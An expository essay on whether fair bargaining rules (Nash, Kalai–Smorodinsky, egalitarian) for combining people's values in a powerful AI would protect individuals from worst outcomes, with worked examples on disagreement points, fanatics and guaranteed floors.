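# Fair bargaining over an AI's values and the worst outcomes for individuals

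## The question and the terms it needs

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how people with conflicting aims can agree on an outcome. Economists use it to model wage talks, the division of resources and the fairness of settlements. It has a more speculative use in AI safety. Suppose that one very powerful AI system came to act for many people, perhaps for everyone. Their wishes would conflict, so there would have to be some way to decide what the AI does. One proposal is that the AI calculate, from what each person values, the agreement they would all reach in a fair negotiation, and then carry it out without any actual talks. It is far from clear whether this would protect every individual from a terrible outcome, including someone whom many others hate.

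Vanessa Kosoy and Wei Dai discussed that question in 2021, in the comments under one of Dai's posts. Dai, a computer engineer known for his writing on decision theory, had argued in the post that most people's morality works more like a status game, in which people win standing by displaying their group's virtues, than like an inquiry into what is right. An AI that faithfully served such beliefs might serve some very cruel ones. Dai wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which humanity succeeds in building AI that follows human values than of one in which a runaway AI kills everything alive.

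Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), answered with a lower bound. She argued that a reasonable way of combining people's values should lead to a future at least as good as one in which the AI builds a private utopia for each person, as cut off from the others as that person wants. Nobody could simulate an existing person in their utopia without that person's consent. Dai asked why combining values should have that result. A large bloc of people might want to simulate some person X to punish X, with only X and a few others objecting. Why wouldn't the settlement protect everyone except X and those few from such treatment?

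Kosoy proposed bargaining in reply. All users negotiate, in the mathematical sense, and if they fail to agree, everyone dies. Since no one accepts a deal they like less than no deal, every user gets an outcome they consider no worse than death. Kosoy did not claim that this resolves the case of X. She thought that under Nash's bargaining rule, the best known, infamous people whom millions would like to hurt might end up better off than dead but still below her lower bound. A rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky looked better to her, and she also suggested a two-stage procedure whose first stage leaves out what people want for one another.

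Kosoy wanted a settlement that the vast majority could accept. By "acceptable" she meant much better than extinction and not worth starting a war or an AI race to improve on. By that standard, X's fate matters to other people too, because anyone who fears ending up in X's place has a reason to fight the project instead of joining it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea that an AI should act on humanity's combined wishes predates this exchange. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an advanced AI do what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together. Under this proposal, known as CEV, the AI would act on those wishes only to the extent that they agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition,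 in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B even though he decided on box A.

The same method can rule out some cruel wishes. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

Some conflicts will remain, and for these CEV has only an outline of a rule. A wish counts for more when more people share it and hold it strongly, and for less when others oppose it. The rule differs from majority voting because a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block a course of action than to start one, but he gave no formula for weighing these factors. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later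 account of the proposal on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, adds that the AI should mostly stay out where volitions fail to agree. For example, nearly everyone agrees that people should not be killed by a runaway AI, so the AI should prevent that, but it should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

Staying out works for pizza because each person can have their own. It does not work for X. The AI either lets the bloc punish X or prevents it, and there is no third option in which the AI takes no side. Making it easier to block than to act does not help much either, since the people who find it intolerable that X should go free can present their wish as an objection too, to any world where X is safe. Arbital comes close to the difficulty in discussing cruelty to animals. A small minority who strongly oppose such cruelty should be able to stop it, on that account,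 because most of humanity would not get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for them. The argument depends on nobody caring very much about doing the harm. Where some people do care very much, one needs a rule that weighs the two sides against each other, and bargaining theory has several exact ones. (The moral parliament, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to let delegates for rival ethical theories negotiate, is a related attempt.)

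### Utility, agreement and disagreement

All of these rules start from expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that, of any two gambles, a person prefers the one with the higher probability-weighted average. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, which start from different points and use degrees of different size but measure the same temperatures. If *u* describes someone's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists invariance under such changes first among the four axioms from which Nash derived the first solution of this kind to the two-person bargaining problem.

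Doubling all of Alice's utility numbers changes nothing about Alice, so we need some further assumption to say that an outcome is worth more utility to her than to Bob. We can still say that one loss is ten times as large for Alice as some gain, because changing the zero or unit of her scale doesn't change that ratio.

When *n* people bargain, each outcome gives a list of *n* payoffs, one per person. The feasible set, *F*, contains every such list that the AI could bring about. If lotteries are allowed, *F* also contains all the weighted averages of those lists. A bargaining problem consists of *F* and the disagreement point, *d*, which is the list of payoffs that people are assumed to get if they reach no agreement. A bargaining rule is a function that takes *F* and *d* and returns one list in *F*.

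The calculation ignores everything about the outcomes except their payoffs. A payoff of 0.5 counts the same whether a person gets it from their own garden or from seeing a neighbour in pain. This is harmless in most uses of the theory, because parties such as firms and unions seldom bargain over whether someone is tortured, but it causes much of the trouble in bargaining over an AI's values.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, by each person's own values. In symbols, the list *y* is a Pareto improvement on *x* if *yᵢ ≥ xᵢ* for every person *i* and *yᵢ > xᵢ* for at least one. In Kosoy's example, Alice's utopia contains something that revolts Bob and that she hardly cares about, and Bob's contains something that revolts Alice and that he hardly cares about. Removing both things makes both people better off. An outcome with no feasible Pareto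 improvement is Pareto efficient, and bargaining rules generally aim for such outcomes. Efficiency alone does not protect people from terrible outcomes, though. If one person enjoys tormenting another, stopping the torment makes the tormentor worse off and so is not a Pareto improvement.

The protection has to come from the disagreement point. A rule that respects it never gives person *i* less than *dᵢ*. Kosoy's guarantee comes from setting *dᵢ* to the value that *i* places on everyone dying, so no agreement can leave *i* below that value.

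In wage talks, the disagreement point is roughly a matter of fact, because if talks fail there will be a strike or a lockout, and both sides can estimate the cost. A negotiation that exists only in an AI's calculations cannot break down, so the designer has to stipulate what failure would mean, and each choice gives the same person a different floor. Kosoy chose extinction, reasoning that without an AI that serves human values, humanity would get one that wipes it out. She also mentioned in passing the world that a randomly chosen user would like best. A third option, common in game theory, gives each person the best they could secure if everyone else set out to hurt them. Kosoy rejected it elsewhere as a horrible place to start, because for Alice it means a world in which everyone else tries to make her life as bad as possible.

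### What counts as a worst outcome

A guarantee against "the worst" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that nobody ends up with less than their disagreement payoff, which is what they would get if bargaining failed. Bargaining rules can guarantee this by construction, but it gives a person little protection if their disagreement payoff is very low.

A stronger guarantee is that nobody gets an outcome they rate as worse than death. From here on, "worst individual outcome" means such an outcome, whatever others gain from it. Whether an outcome counts depends on the person's own ranking, which does not change when the designer moves the disagreement point.

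A person might also mean something close to the worst they can imagine. Many conditions that some people consider worse than death are far less extreme than that, and a rule could conceivably protect people from prolonged torture while leaving some of them in lives they would rather not have.

A numerical example shows how these differ. Suppose a person rates their own death at 0, a very good life at 1 and the worst torment they can conceive of at −100. If failed talks would leave them at −50, they would vote for an agreement that gives them −40, because it is better than failure. That outcome is still far worse for them than being dead, though less than halfway to the worst they can conceive of. Someone who hears only that the rule guarantees everyone at least their disagreement payoff could easily miss that it allows such an outcome.

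Kosoy's choice of everyone dying as the disagreement point is attractive because it makes the weakest guarantee and the one about death nearly the same. But a mother might rate her own death, with her children alive and well, at 0, and the death of everyone including her children at −10. An agreement she values at −5 is better for her than everyone dying, so the proposal allows it, even though she would rather be the only one to die. Kosoy's proposal therefore ensures only that nobody does worse than they would if everyone died. The difference between the two guarantees can be large for people who care a lot about others, though it vanishes for those who care little.

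Dai also made a complaint that concerns none of these. He wrote that a universe of private utopias might fall so far short of the best possible one that a utilitarian would be nearly as disappointed with it as with extinction. This objection is about unrealized good, and even a person living extremely well can hold it.

### Fanatics

Most of the danger to individuals comes from fanatics. In this report, a fanatic is someone who sincerely, not as a tactic, values severe harm to others or refuses any world in which those people go unpunished. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with observing that people who "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic" want to do harm can gain outsized power in one kind of idealised negotiation.

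Such a person may simply be cruel, but need not be. Someone who believes that heretics deserve endless torment may well see this as justice, but is a fanatic in this sense if they would still believe it after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments. Fred is not a fanatic, because he would be horrified at his plan once he had outgrown his hatred. Dai's bloc might be made up of fanatics or of people like Fred.

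A fanatic wants to cause harm for its own sake, whereas a blackmailer threatens a harm he would rather not carry out, because he hopes for payment. If it is clear that no payment will come, the blackmailer has no reason to carry out the harm and little reason to have threatened it, but the fanatic still wants it. The two can be hard to tell apart because both declare that they place a high value on somebody's suffering, and a rule that uses only declared payoffs will treat them alike.

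Selfish people do not care what becomes of others and may hurt them as a side effect of competing for the same land or job. An AI that could produce enough of everything would remove most such conflicts. The utility of a purely selfish person *i* depends only on *xᵢ*, that person's own experiences, so a private utopia can satisfy them completely. A fanatic's utility depends on *xⱼ*, the experiences of some other person *j*, and rises as *j*'s life gets worse. Private wealth cannot satisfy that wish, although it might compensate the fanatic for its frustration.

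Philosophers use "fanaticism" differently, to mean the willingness to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide a choice. Such a fanatic would give up a guaranteed good life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently vast reward. The fanatics in a bargaining problem may treat small probabilities much as other people do. If anything, their potential victims come closer to the philosophers' sense, since anyone who thinks torture is many thousands of times worse than a good life is good will refuse a good life that carries even a very slight chance of torture.

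### The hundred-person case

A small numerical example makes the rules easier to compare. Ninety-nine ordinary people and one fanatic have to agree on one of three outcomes, or on a lottery over them. In Plenty, the ordinary people live very well and the fanatic gets nothing they value. In Hell, the fanatic does whatever they want to everyone else. Concession lies between the two. The ordinary people give up everything that made Plenty worth having, which leaves them no better off than dead, and the fanatic gets half as much as in Hell. A fourth outcome, Extinction, is listed only for comparison.

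| Outcome | Each ordinary person | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 1 | 0 |
| Concession | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell | −R | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

The case is invented, with payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic, and its figures are calculated from the table, not taken from the literature. It reverses the numbers in Dai's example, where a crowd wanted to harm one person, to see how far a single set of values can change the result for everyone else. It assumes that the AI knows all the payoffs, that ordinary people rate their own death and everyone's death equally, and that the fanatic rates extinction at 0. A fanatic who would rather everyone died than see their enemies thrive would rate extinction above Plenty.

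Because each person's scale is arbitrary, the numbers have meaning only within a column. The fanatic's 0.5 means that they would be indifferent between Concession and a coin toss between Hell and Plenty. Plenty for an ordinary person and Hell for the fanatic both score 1, but this match has no meaning without a way of comparing utilities between people.

The harm ratio, R, is how many times worse Hell is for an ordinary person than Plenty is good, both measured from extinction. This means an ordinary person is indifferent between certain extinction and a lottery that gives Hell with probability 1/(1 + R) and Plenty otherwise. If R is 9, they would accept up to a 1 in 10 chance of Hell for a chance at Plenty rather than choose extinction, and if R is 99, up to a 1 in 100 chance. The 2023 note on Arbital uses nearly the same figures: 1% of the population would like to create Hell for everybody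 but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared to nothing.

The conceded share, *t*, is the weight on Concession in a mixture of Plenty and Concession. An ordinary person gets 1 − *t* from this mixture and the fanatic gets *t*/2. At *t* = 0.2, the payoffs are 0.8 and 0.1.

A second way to give the fanatic 0.1 is a lottery with one chance in 10 of Hell and nine of Plenty. When R is 9, this leaves an ordinary person at 0, whereas Concession would leave them at 0.8. In general, each unit of payoff for the fanatic takes 2 units from an ordinary person through Concession and 1 + R units through Hell, so Concession does less harm whenever R is greater than 1. In that case, no Pareto-efficient agreement can include a chance of Hell and leave the ordinary people at least as well off as under extinction, because replacing the Hell with more Concession would leave the fanatic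 just as well off and the other 99 better off. The efficient agreements that do include Hell combine it only with Concession, and all of them are worse than death for 99 people. Certain Hell is one of them, since any move away from it makes the fanatic worse off.

This reassuring result depends on there being something like Concession that the fanatic will accept instead. A fanatic who refuses any world in which the others go unpunished would not accept it. Without Concession, only a chance of Hell gives the fanatic anything, so every lottery between Plenty and Hell is efficient. If R is again 9 and the chance of Hell is 5%, an ordinary person's expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 and the fanatic's is 0.05. Everyone prefers this agreement to extinction, so it satisfies Kosoy's guarantee, but it leaves a 5% chance that 99 people end up in Hell. A floor on expected utility limits that chance,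 and the limit gets tighter as R grows, but it does not reduce the chance to zero.

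## What each bargaining rule guarantees

The best-known bargaining rules come from Nash, from Kalai and Smorodinsky, and from Kalai alone. All three measure each person's gain over their disagreement payoff and exclude agreements that leave anyone below that payoff. They differ in how they trade one person's gain against another's.

### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should expect to get when they can cooperate in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's tastes in full and bargain equally well, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption is a fair simplification for a buyer and a seller, but it fits badly where one party would like to hurt the other, unless something stops them from doing so outside the agreement.

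Nash did not start from a formula. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them. In today's terms there are four:

- Efficiency. The chosen agreement has no feasible Pareto improvement.
- Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain the same.
- Scale invariance. A new zero or unit for someone's utility scale changes the numbers but not the outcome.
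- Contraction independence. If some options that the rule did not choose turn out to be unavailable, the choice stays the same. (Nash's successors often call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives".)

The rule that satisfies all four picks the feasible list *x* that maximises the product of everyone's gains,

(*x₁ − d₁*) × (*x₂ − d₂*) × … × (*xₙ − dₙ*),

among the lists with *xᵢ ≥ dᵢ* for every person. The formula needs that last restriction, because two large losses would otherwise multiply to a large positive number.

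Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small things between them and have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, which makes 60. If Bill also gave his box, Jack's gain would rise to 6 but Bill's would fall to 8, and the product would drop to 48. The two scales can't be compared, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean that he got the better deal.

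Scale invariance, symmetry, efficiency and contraction independence together require choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains over disagreement. To see why, we can set both disagreement payoffs to 0 and choose the units so that this agreement gives each person exactly 1, which scale invariance allows. No feasible agreement can now have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, we could mix a small chance of it with (1, 1) and get a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have had the largest product. The whole feasible set lies on one side of the line *u₁ + u₂ = 2*, so we can enlarge it to a square that has one side on that line and is symmetric between the two people. In the square, symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice. The original set is the square with some unchosen options removed, so by contraction independence (1, 1) is the choice there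 too.

None of the four axioms requires a floor, yet the resulting rule has one. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) replaced efficiency with the requirement that everyone end up strictly better off than at the disagreement point, kept the other three axioms, and derived the same rule. Neither efficiency nor a floor implies the other in general, so this result depends on the other three axioms as well. Roth also considered a weaker floor, which lets people end up exactly at the disagreement point. That version allows one other rule, which always gives the parties their disagreement payoffs. If disagreement means extinction, that rule satisfies the weaker floor even though everyone always dies.

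Some applications call for unequal influence. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, describes a weighted version that raises each gain to a power *pᵢ*, where the powers add up to 1. These weighted rules satisfy every axiom except symmetry. When two people divide something that both value in proportion to its amount, each gets a share equal to their weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the weighted rule for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories take the place of the bargaining parties, and each theory's weight is the probability that the person gives it. They point out that maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

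*p₁* log(*x₁ − d₁*) + … + *pₙ* log(*xₙ − dₙ*).

The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so an outcome that pushes anyone down to their floor scores very badly. A person with a small enough weight can still end up just above their floor, but no choice of weights puts anyone below it.

### Equal shares of what each could hope for

Contraction independence has drawn more criticism than the other axioms. Suppose that Alice and Bob have disagreement payoffs of 0 and can agree on (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these. Nash's rule gives them 0.75 each. Then a new option is added that gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.7. For every payoff to Alice above 0, the most that Bob can get is now higher, but Nash's rule switches to the new option and Bob's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

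Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the disputed axiom with one that they called individual monotonicity. It involves each person's aspiration payoff *aᵢ*, the most that person *i* could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. If new options appear and the other people's aspiration payoffs do not change, person *i* must not lose by it. In two-person problems this axiom, together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, again leaves one rule. It picks

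*x = d + k(a − d)*

with the largest feasible *k*, so that everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. For Alice and Bob, *k* is 0.75 before the new option appears and about 0.77 afterwards, and both of them benefit.

Because *aᵢ* counts only agreements that give everyone at least their disagreement payoff, a sadist cannot base a claim on a world of torment that puts the victims below theirs. In a variant that Kalai and Rosenthal studied in 1978, *aᵢ* is the maximum over all feasible outcomes, so the sadist's claim would count. The final agreement would still give everyone at least their disagreement payoff, but it would give more to people who wanted worse things done to others.

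With three or more people, the rule can select disagreement even when an agreement would benefit everyone. Roth (1979) gave an example in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*. Three people start from 0 and can agree on (0, 1, 1), on (1, 0, 1) or on a lottery over these two and disagreement. Each person's highest possible payoff is 1, so the rule requires equal payoffs. But the third person gets 1 from both options, while each option gives 1 to only one of the other two, so the payoffs are equal only at (0, 0, 0), which is disagreement. If disagreement meant extinction, the rule applied literally would have everyone die, even though a coin toss between the two options would give expected payoffs of (0.5, 0.5, 1).

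Roth went on to prove that no formula can satisfy all the axioms. If the example is enlarged so that the three people can have any payoffs between 0 and 1 that add up to no more than 2, everyone's position is the same, so a symmetric and efficient rule gives each of them ⅔. In the smaller problem, any efficient rule gives the third person 1. Enlarging the problem therefore lowers the third person's payoff by ⅓ without changing anyone's aspiration payoff, which monotonicity forbids.

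Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, repaired the rule by weakening the monotonicity axiom so that it compares fewer pairs of problems. His version first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's example this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), because the first two people cannot both get more than half their hopes, and the third does not have to give up anything to match them.

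Economists usually avoid the breakdown more simply, by assuming that people can throw utility away. The third person could then discard half of their payoff, and the rule would return (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is better than nothing. This assumption is harmless when the payoffs come from money, but doubtful when people care about each other's lives, because making the third person worse off might please the first and horrify the second.

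*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents who cannot communicate might still settle on a compromise. In one example, a unit of surplus can be divided between a goal that two people share and the goal of a third. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives half to each goal, as though the pair were one person, while Nash's rule gives two thirds to the shared goal. Treutlein thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky result is plainly wrong. Someone worried about large blocs with a common hatred might disagree, because a rule that ignores how many people share a wish gives such blocs no extra influence for their size.

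### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution drops scale invariance. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, derived a family of rules that compare utilities between people, and in its symmetric member everyone gains the same amount:

*x = d + g(1, 1, …, 1)*, with the largest feasible *g*.

Unlike the other two rules, it satisfies a very strong form of monotonicity: nobody ever loses when more agreements become possible. It can leave some people short of gains they could have had without making anyone else worse off. As with Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, this can be fixed by maximising the smallest gain, then the next smallest, and so on.

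This rule's guarantee depends on a common unit of utility, which the other two rules don't need. If an AI's designers double all of one person's utility numbers, that person needs less in real terms to reach any given number, so the rule gives them less.

### One problem under all three rules

Kıbrıs gives the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. They bargain over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the country may charge on imports from the Union. If talks fail, both get a payoff of 0. In one scenario, the Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the country's is √*t*, so the frontier is curved and each equal increase in the tariff is worth less to the country than the one before.

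Nash's rule maximises (1 − *t*)√*t*. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *t* = 2*t*, so *t* = ⅓. Both sides have an aspiration payoff of 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the tariff at which 1 − *t* = √*t*, which is about 0.38. The egalitarian rule gives the same equation here. If the Union's payoff numbers are doubled, which doesn't change what the Union prefers, the egalitarian equation becomes 2(1 − *t*) = √*t* and its tariff rises to about 0.61, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's stays at 0.38.

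| Rule | Tariff | Union's payoff | Country's payoff | Tariff after doubling the Union's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

If the country's payoff were simply *t*, all three rules would set the tariff at ½ on the original scales. Because its payoff is curved, the country gets a lower tariff under every rule, and the lowest under Nash's. The curve means that the country is averse to risk, so it would rather have a certain tariff of ½ than toss a coin for all or nothing. Kıbrıs reports more generally that, under Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. In a negotiation over the future, timid people would therefore get less than if they were bolder, though still no less than their disagreement payoffs.

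### From a floor to safety

The case for fair bargaining as a protection against terrible outcomes comes down to a short argument:

1. The rule never leaves anyone below the disagreement point.
2. The disagreement point is tolerable for everyone.
3. So nobody's outcome is intolerable.

The bargaining rules of Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Kalai consider only agreements that leave each person at least as well off as at the disagreement point. If that point is tolerable for everyone, so is the agreement, provided that each person's own ranking decides what is tolerable for them. But the rules don't guarantee that the disagreement point is tolerable, because every axiom above applies equally well when somebody is in agony at that point.

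The axioms prevent a rule from treating someone differently because they would fare terribly if talks failed. Suppose someone would live comfortably if talks failed, and we subtract a million from all of their payoffs, including the disagreement payoff. Their gains from each agreement stay the same, so all three rules return the same agreement. The rules therefore give the same weight to a person who would be comfortable without an agreement and a person who would be in torment, provided their possible gains are the same. Anyone who thinks the second person has a stronger claim has to add that through the choice of disagreement point or an extra constraint.

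Even the first premise requires that some agreement meet every floor at once. Textbook problems assume this. It also holds automatically when the disagreement point is something the AI could bring about, such as extinction, because the parties could always agree on that. It can fail when designers set a minimum for each person separately. In the hundred-person case, suppose they promise every ordinary person 0.8 and the fanatic 0.2, with R greater than 1. The way to give the fanatic 0.2 that takes the least from the ordinary people is to concede a share of *t* = 0.4, which leaves them at 0.6, so no agreement keeps both promises. There is then no agreement over which to maximize the Nash product, and the designers have to decide whose minimum to lower, which none of the rules determines.

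The first premise also covers only expected payoffs, so it allows the small chance of Hell that remains in the hundred-person case without Concession. Nash accepted lotteries and said a fair bargain might use one to decide which of the two people gains.

### How the disagreement point moves the choice

The disagreement point sets the floor and also affects which of the acceptable agreements the rule picks. Suppose two people choose between option A, worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B, worth 4 and 6. If both get 0 when talks fail, the Nash product is 20 for A and 24 for B, so the rule picks B. If failure instead leaves the first person with -10,000 and the second with -2, their gains are 10,002 and 12 from A, and 10,004 and 8 from B. The rule now picks A, because its product is 120,024 and B's is 80,032.

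A and B haven't changed, and the first person still wants B as much as before, but they get A because they now have a disaster to escape. The 2 extra units that B would bring them are negligible compared with a gain of 10,000, while for the second person the difference between A and B is still a large part of the whole gain.

The reversal also occurs under rules other than Nash's, and when the two people may agree on a lottery instead of choosing one option outright. The chances of B below assume that a lottery is allowed and, for the egalitarian rule, that the two people's numbers are comparable.

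| Rule | Chance of B when failure is worth (0, 0) | Chance of B when failure is worth (−10,000, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75% | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 56% | 0.06% |
| Egalitarian (largest smallest gain) | 100% | 0 |

The people with the most to fear if bargaining fails tend to get the least from the agreement. Real negotiations also work this way, but that doesn't settle whether an AI should reproduce the pattern.

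The designers of an imagined negotiation have to stipulate its disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who face the same task with moral theories, recommend picking a point that makes the whole theory give satisfactory answers. Much of the ethical judgment therefore goes into choosing the point, before anyone applies the bargaining rule. Their candidates include a world in which the agent does nothing and the "anti-utopia point", which gives each party the lowest payoff they would get from any available option.

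The anti-utopia point has the unpleasant property that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins, as a completed version of the paper's example shows. A grant-maker is split equally between a moral theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The first three applications are for cash transfers, worth (10, 10) to the two theories, leaflets promoting veganism, worth (20, 0), and the eradication of a disease, worth (15, 9). The lowest payoffs, 10 and 0, are the disagreement point, and eradication has the largest Nash product, at 5 × 9 = 45. A fourth application is for headache research that would inject huge numbers of rats with random chemicals, worth (−50, 0). Nobody would fund it, but it lowers the first theory's disagreement payoff from 10 to −50. The products are now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication, so cash wins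 and the payoff to the theory that counts the rats falls from 15 to 10.

This is alarming when the bargainers are people rather than theories. If an AI became able to inflict worse torments on someone, that ability alone would lower the person's disagreement payoff and leave them with a worse agreement, even if no one ever seriously proposed the torment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest payoffs over efficient options only. This excludes the rat experiment, because it was bad for one theory and no better for the other. But if a fanatic wants the torment, it may be efficient, and then it still counts.

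A bargaining rule can guarantee someone a minimum payoff without letting that minimum affect the rest of the bargain. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, contrast two ways for a guaranteed payoff to enter Nash's formula. One subtracts it from the person's payoff before multiplying, as with an ordinary disagreement payoff. The other leaves it out of the product and uses it only as a constraint, ruling out agreements that give the person less. Suppose Alice and Bob divide one unit of something, and Alice is guaranteed 0.3. With subtraction, they split the remaining 0.7 equally, so Alice gets 0.65. With a constraint, they split the whole unit equally, because 0.5 already exceeds her guarantee. If Alice is guaranteed 0.6, she gets 0.8 with subtraction and 0.6 with a constraint.

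Ray and Vohra's results concern threats by groups to break away, which act only as constraints in their theory. They also cite Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who argued in 1989, from experiments and a model of the talks, that a single party's outside option should also act only as a constraint if using it means abandoning the talks. An AI's designers could use this distinction to protect people without giving them more bargaining power. The designers could require that nobody's outcome be worse than death by that person's own ranking, and measure gains from some other point. A high guarantee would then bring a fanatic nothing beyond the guarantee itself. But the designers would be adding this constraint themselves, and like any other list of minimums, it could fail if no agreement satisfied all of them.

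### Why adding up utilities gives no floor

Instead of bargaining, an AI could follow the utilitarian rule and maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. Measuring each person's utility from their disagreement payoff subtracts the same constant from every option's total, so the ranking of the options does not change. Kıbrıs therefore classes the utilitarian rule as one that ignores the disagreement point and can leave people below it. For example, if a thousand people would each gain 0.1 from seeing X suffer and X would lose 50, making X suffer raises the sum by 50.

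Putting everyone's utilities on a common scale first does not always prevent this. A popular method adjusts the scales so that each person's payoffs vary by the same amount across the options, which its supporters argue gives everyone equal influence. Treutlein gives a counterexample with two players. Without a deal both get 0, and one possible compromise gives the first player −1 and the second player 3. Their payoffs vary equally across the options, so the method treats their units as equal and recommends the compromise, which has a total of 2, even though the first player would do better without a deal.

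Designers can solve this problem by adding a participation constraint, which removes every option that leaves someone below their disagreement payoff. The AI then maximises the sum over the remaining options. In Treutlein's example, only the outcome without a deal remains, because every other option leaves the first player worse off than having no deal.

As Treutlein also explains, any efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of utilities, including the one Nash's rule picks, so adding utilities is not itself the problem. What matters is when the weights are fixed. Differentiating the logarithm of the product shows that person *i*'s weight at the Nash agreement is 1/(*xᵢ − dᵢ*). This weight grows without limit as someone gets close to their floor, and at some point no gain to others can outweigh pushing them further down. Weights fixed in advance do not grow in this way. The same formula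 explains the reversal between A and B, because a person who gains 10,002 gets a weight of about one ten-thousandth.

### Whether a fair result has to copy bargaining power

Supporters of Nash's rule can appeal to more than its axioms. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to derive a solution, one from general properties a solution should have and one from a model of the steps in the players' negotiation. If both lead to the same rule, that looks like evidence that the rule captures something real about bargaining.

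The best-known model of the steps of bargaining is a game of alternating offers that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. Alice proposes an agreement, Bob accepts it or makes a counteroffer, and they continue taking turns until one of them accepts. Both players prefer to reach any given agreement sooner. In one version, talks continue after each refusal with probability δ, and otherwise both players get their disagreement payoffs, which we can set to 0.

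Call Alice's proposal *x* and Bob's *y*. Alice offers Bob just enough to make him indifferent between accepting and waiting for his own turn, so *x*(Bob) = δ·*y*(Bob). For the same reason, *y*(Alice) = δ·*x*(Alice). The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product, δ·*x*(Alice)·*y*(Bob). As δ approaches 1, waiting reduces payoffs very little and the proposals move towards each other. Because both are efficient and their products are equal, they lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product, which is the Nash solution, and converge on it. Kıbrıs credits this result to a 1986 paper by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. When the players divide a single unit, whoever proposes first gets 1/(1 + δ), which is 0.526 if δ is 0.9 and 0.503 if it is 0.99.

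The equal split depends on equal patience, however. Suppose that with each round of waiting, a payoff loses 1% of its value to Alice and 2% to Bob. If Alice makes the first offer, the same reasoning gives her about two thirds of the unit. The more patient bargainer gets a larger share in this model, and patience has little to do with what anybody deserves.

Kıbrıs distinguishes between rules that describe how people bargain, as Nash meant his to do, and rules that recommend an agreement, as an arbitrator might. An AI that calculates an agreement from people's values is much closer to the arbitrator. Nobody in the calculation has to wait for an answer, gets tired or runs out of money, so impatience would reduce someone's share only if the designers decided it should.

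The strategic argument also assumes that either player can cause disagreement by refusing for long enough, which is why the other player has to offer them something. This assumption does not hold if the disagreement point is extinction, because hardly anyone alive could cause human extinction by refusing to sign an agreement. If the AI bargains on everyone's behalf as though each person could, it gives billions of people, including fanatics, a veto they did not have before. That may be right, as a way of making sure that nobody's life counts for nothing, but it is an ethical decision, and the alternating-offers game gives no reason for it.

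Treutlein, too, prefers Nash's rule to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, partly because more models of negotiation lead to it. He reports that his searches for work linking each rule to such models found more than ten times as many papers for Nash's. Counting papers makes sense for his purpose, because his agents have to guess which compromise distant strangers will settle on, and a famous and simple rule is a good guess. An AI that carries out the agreement itself doesn't have to make that guess.

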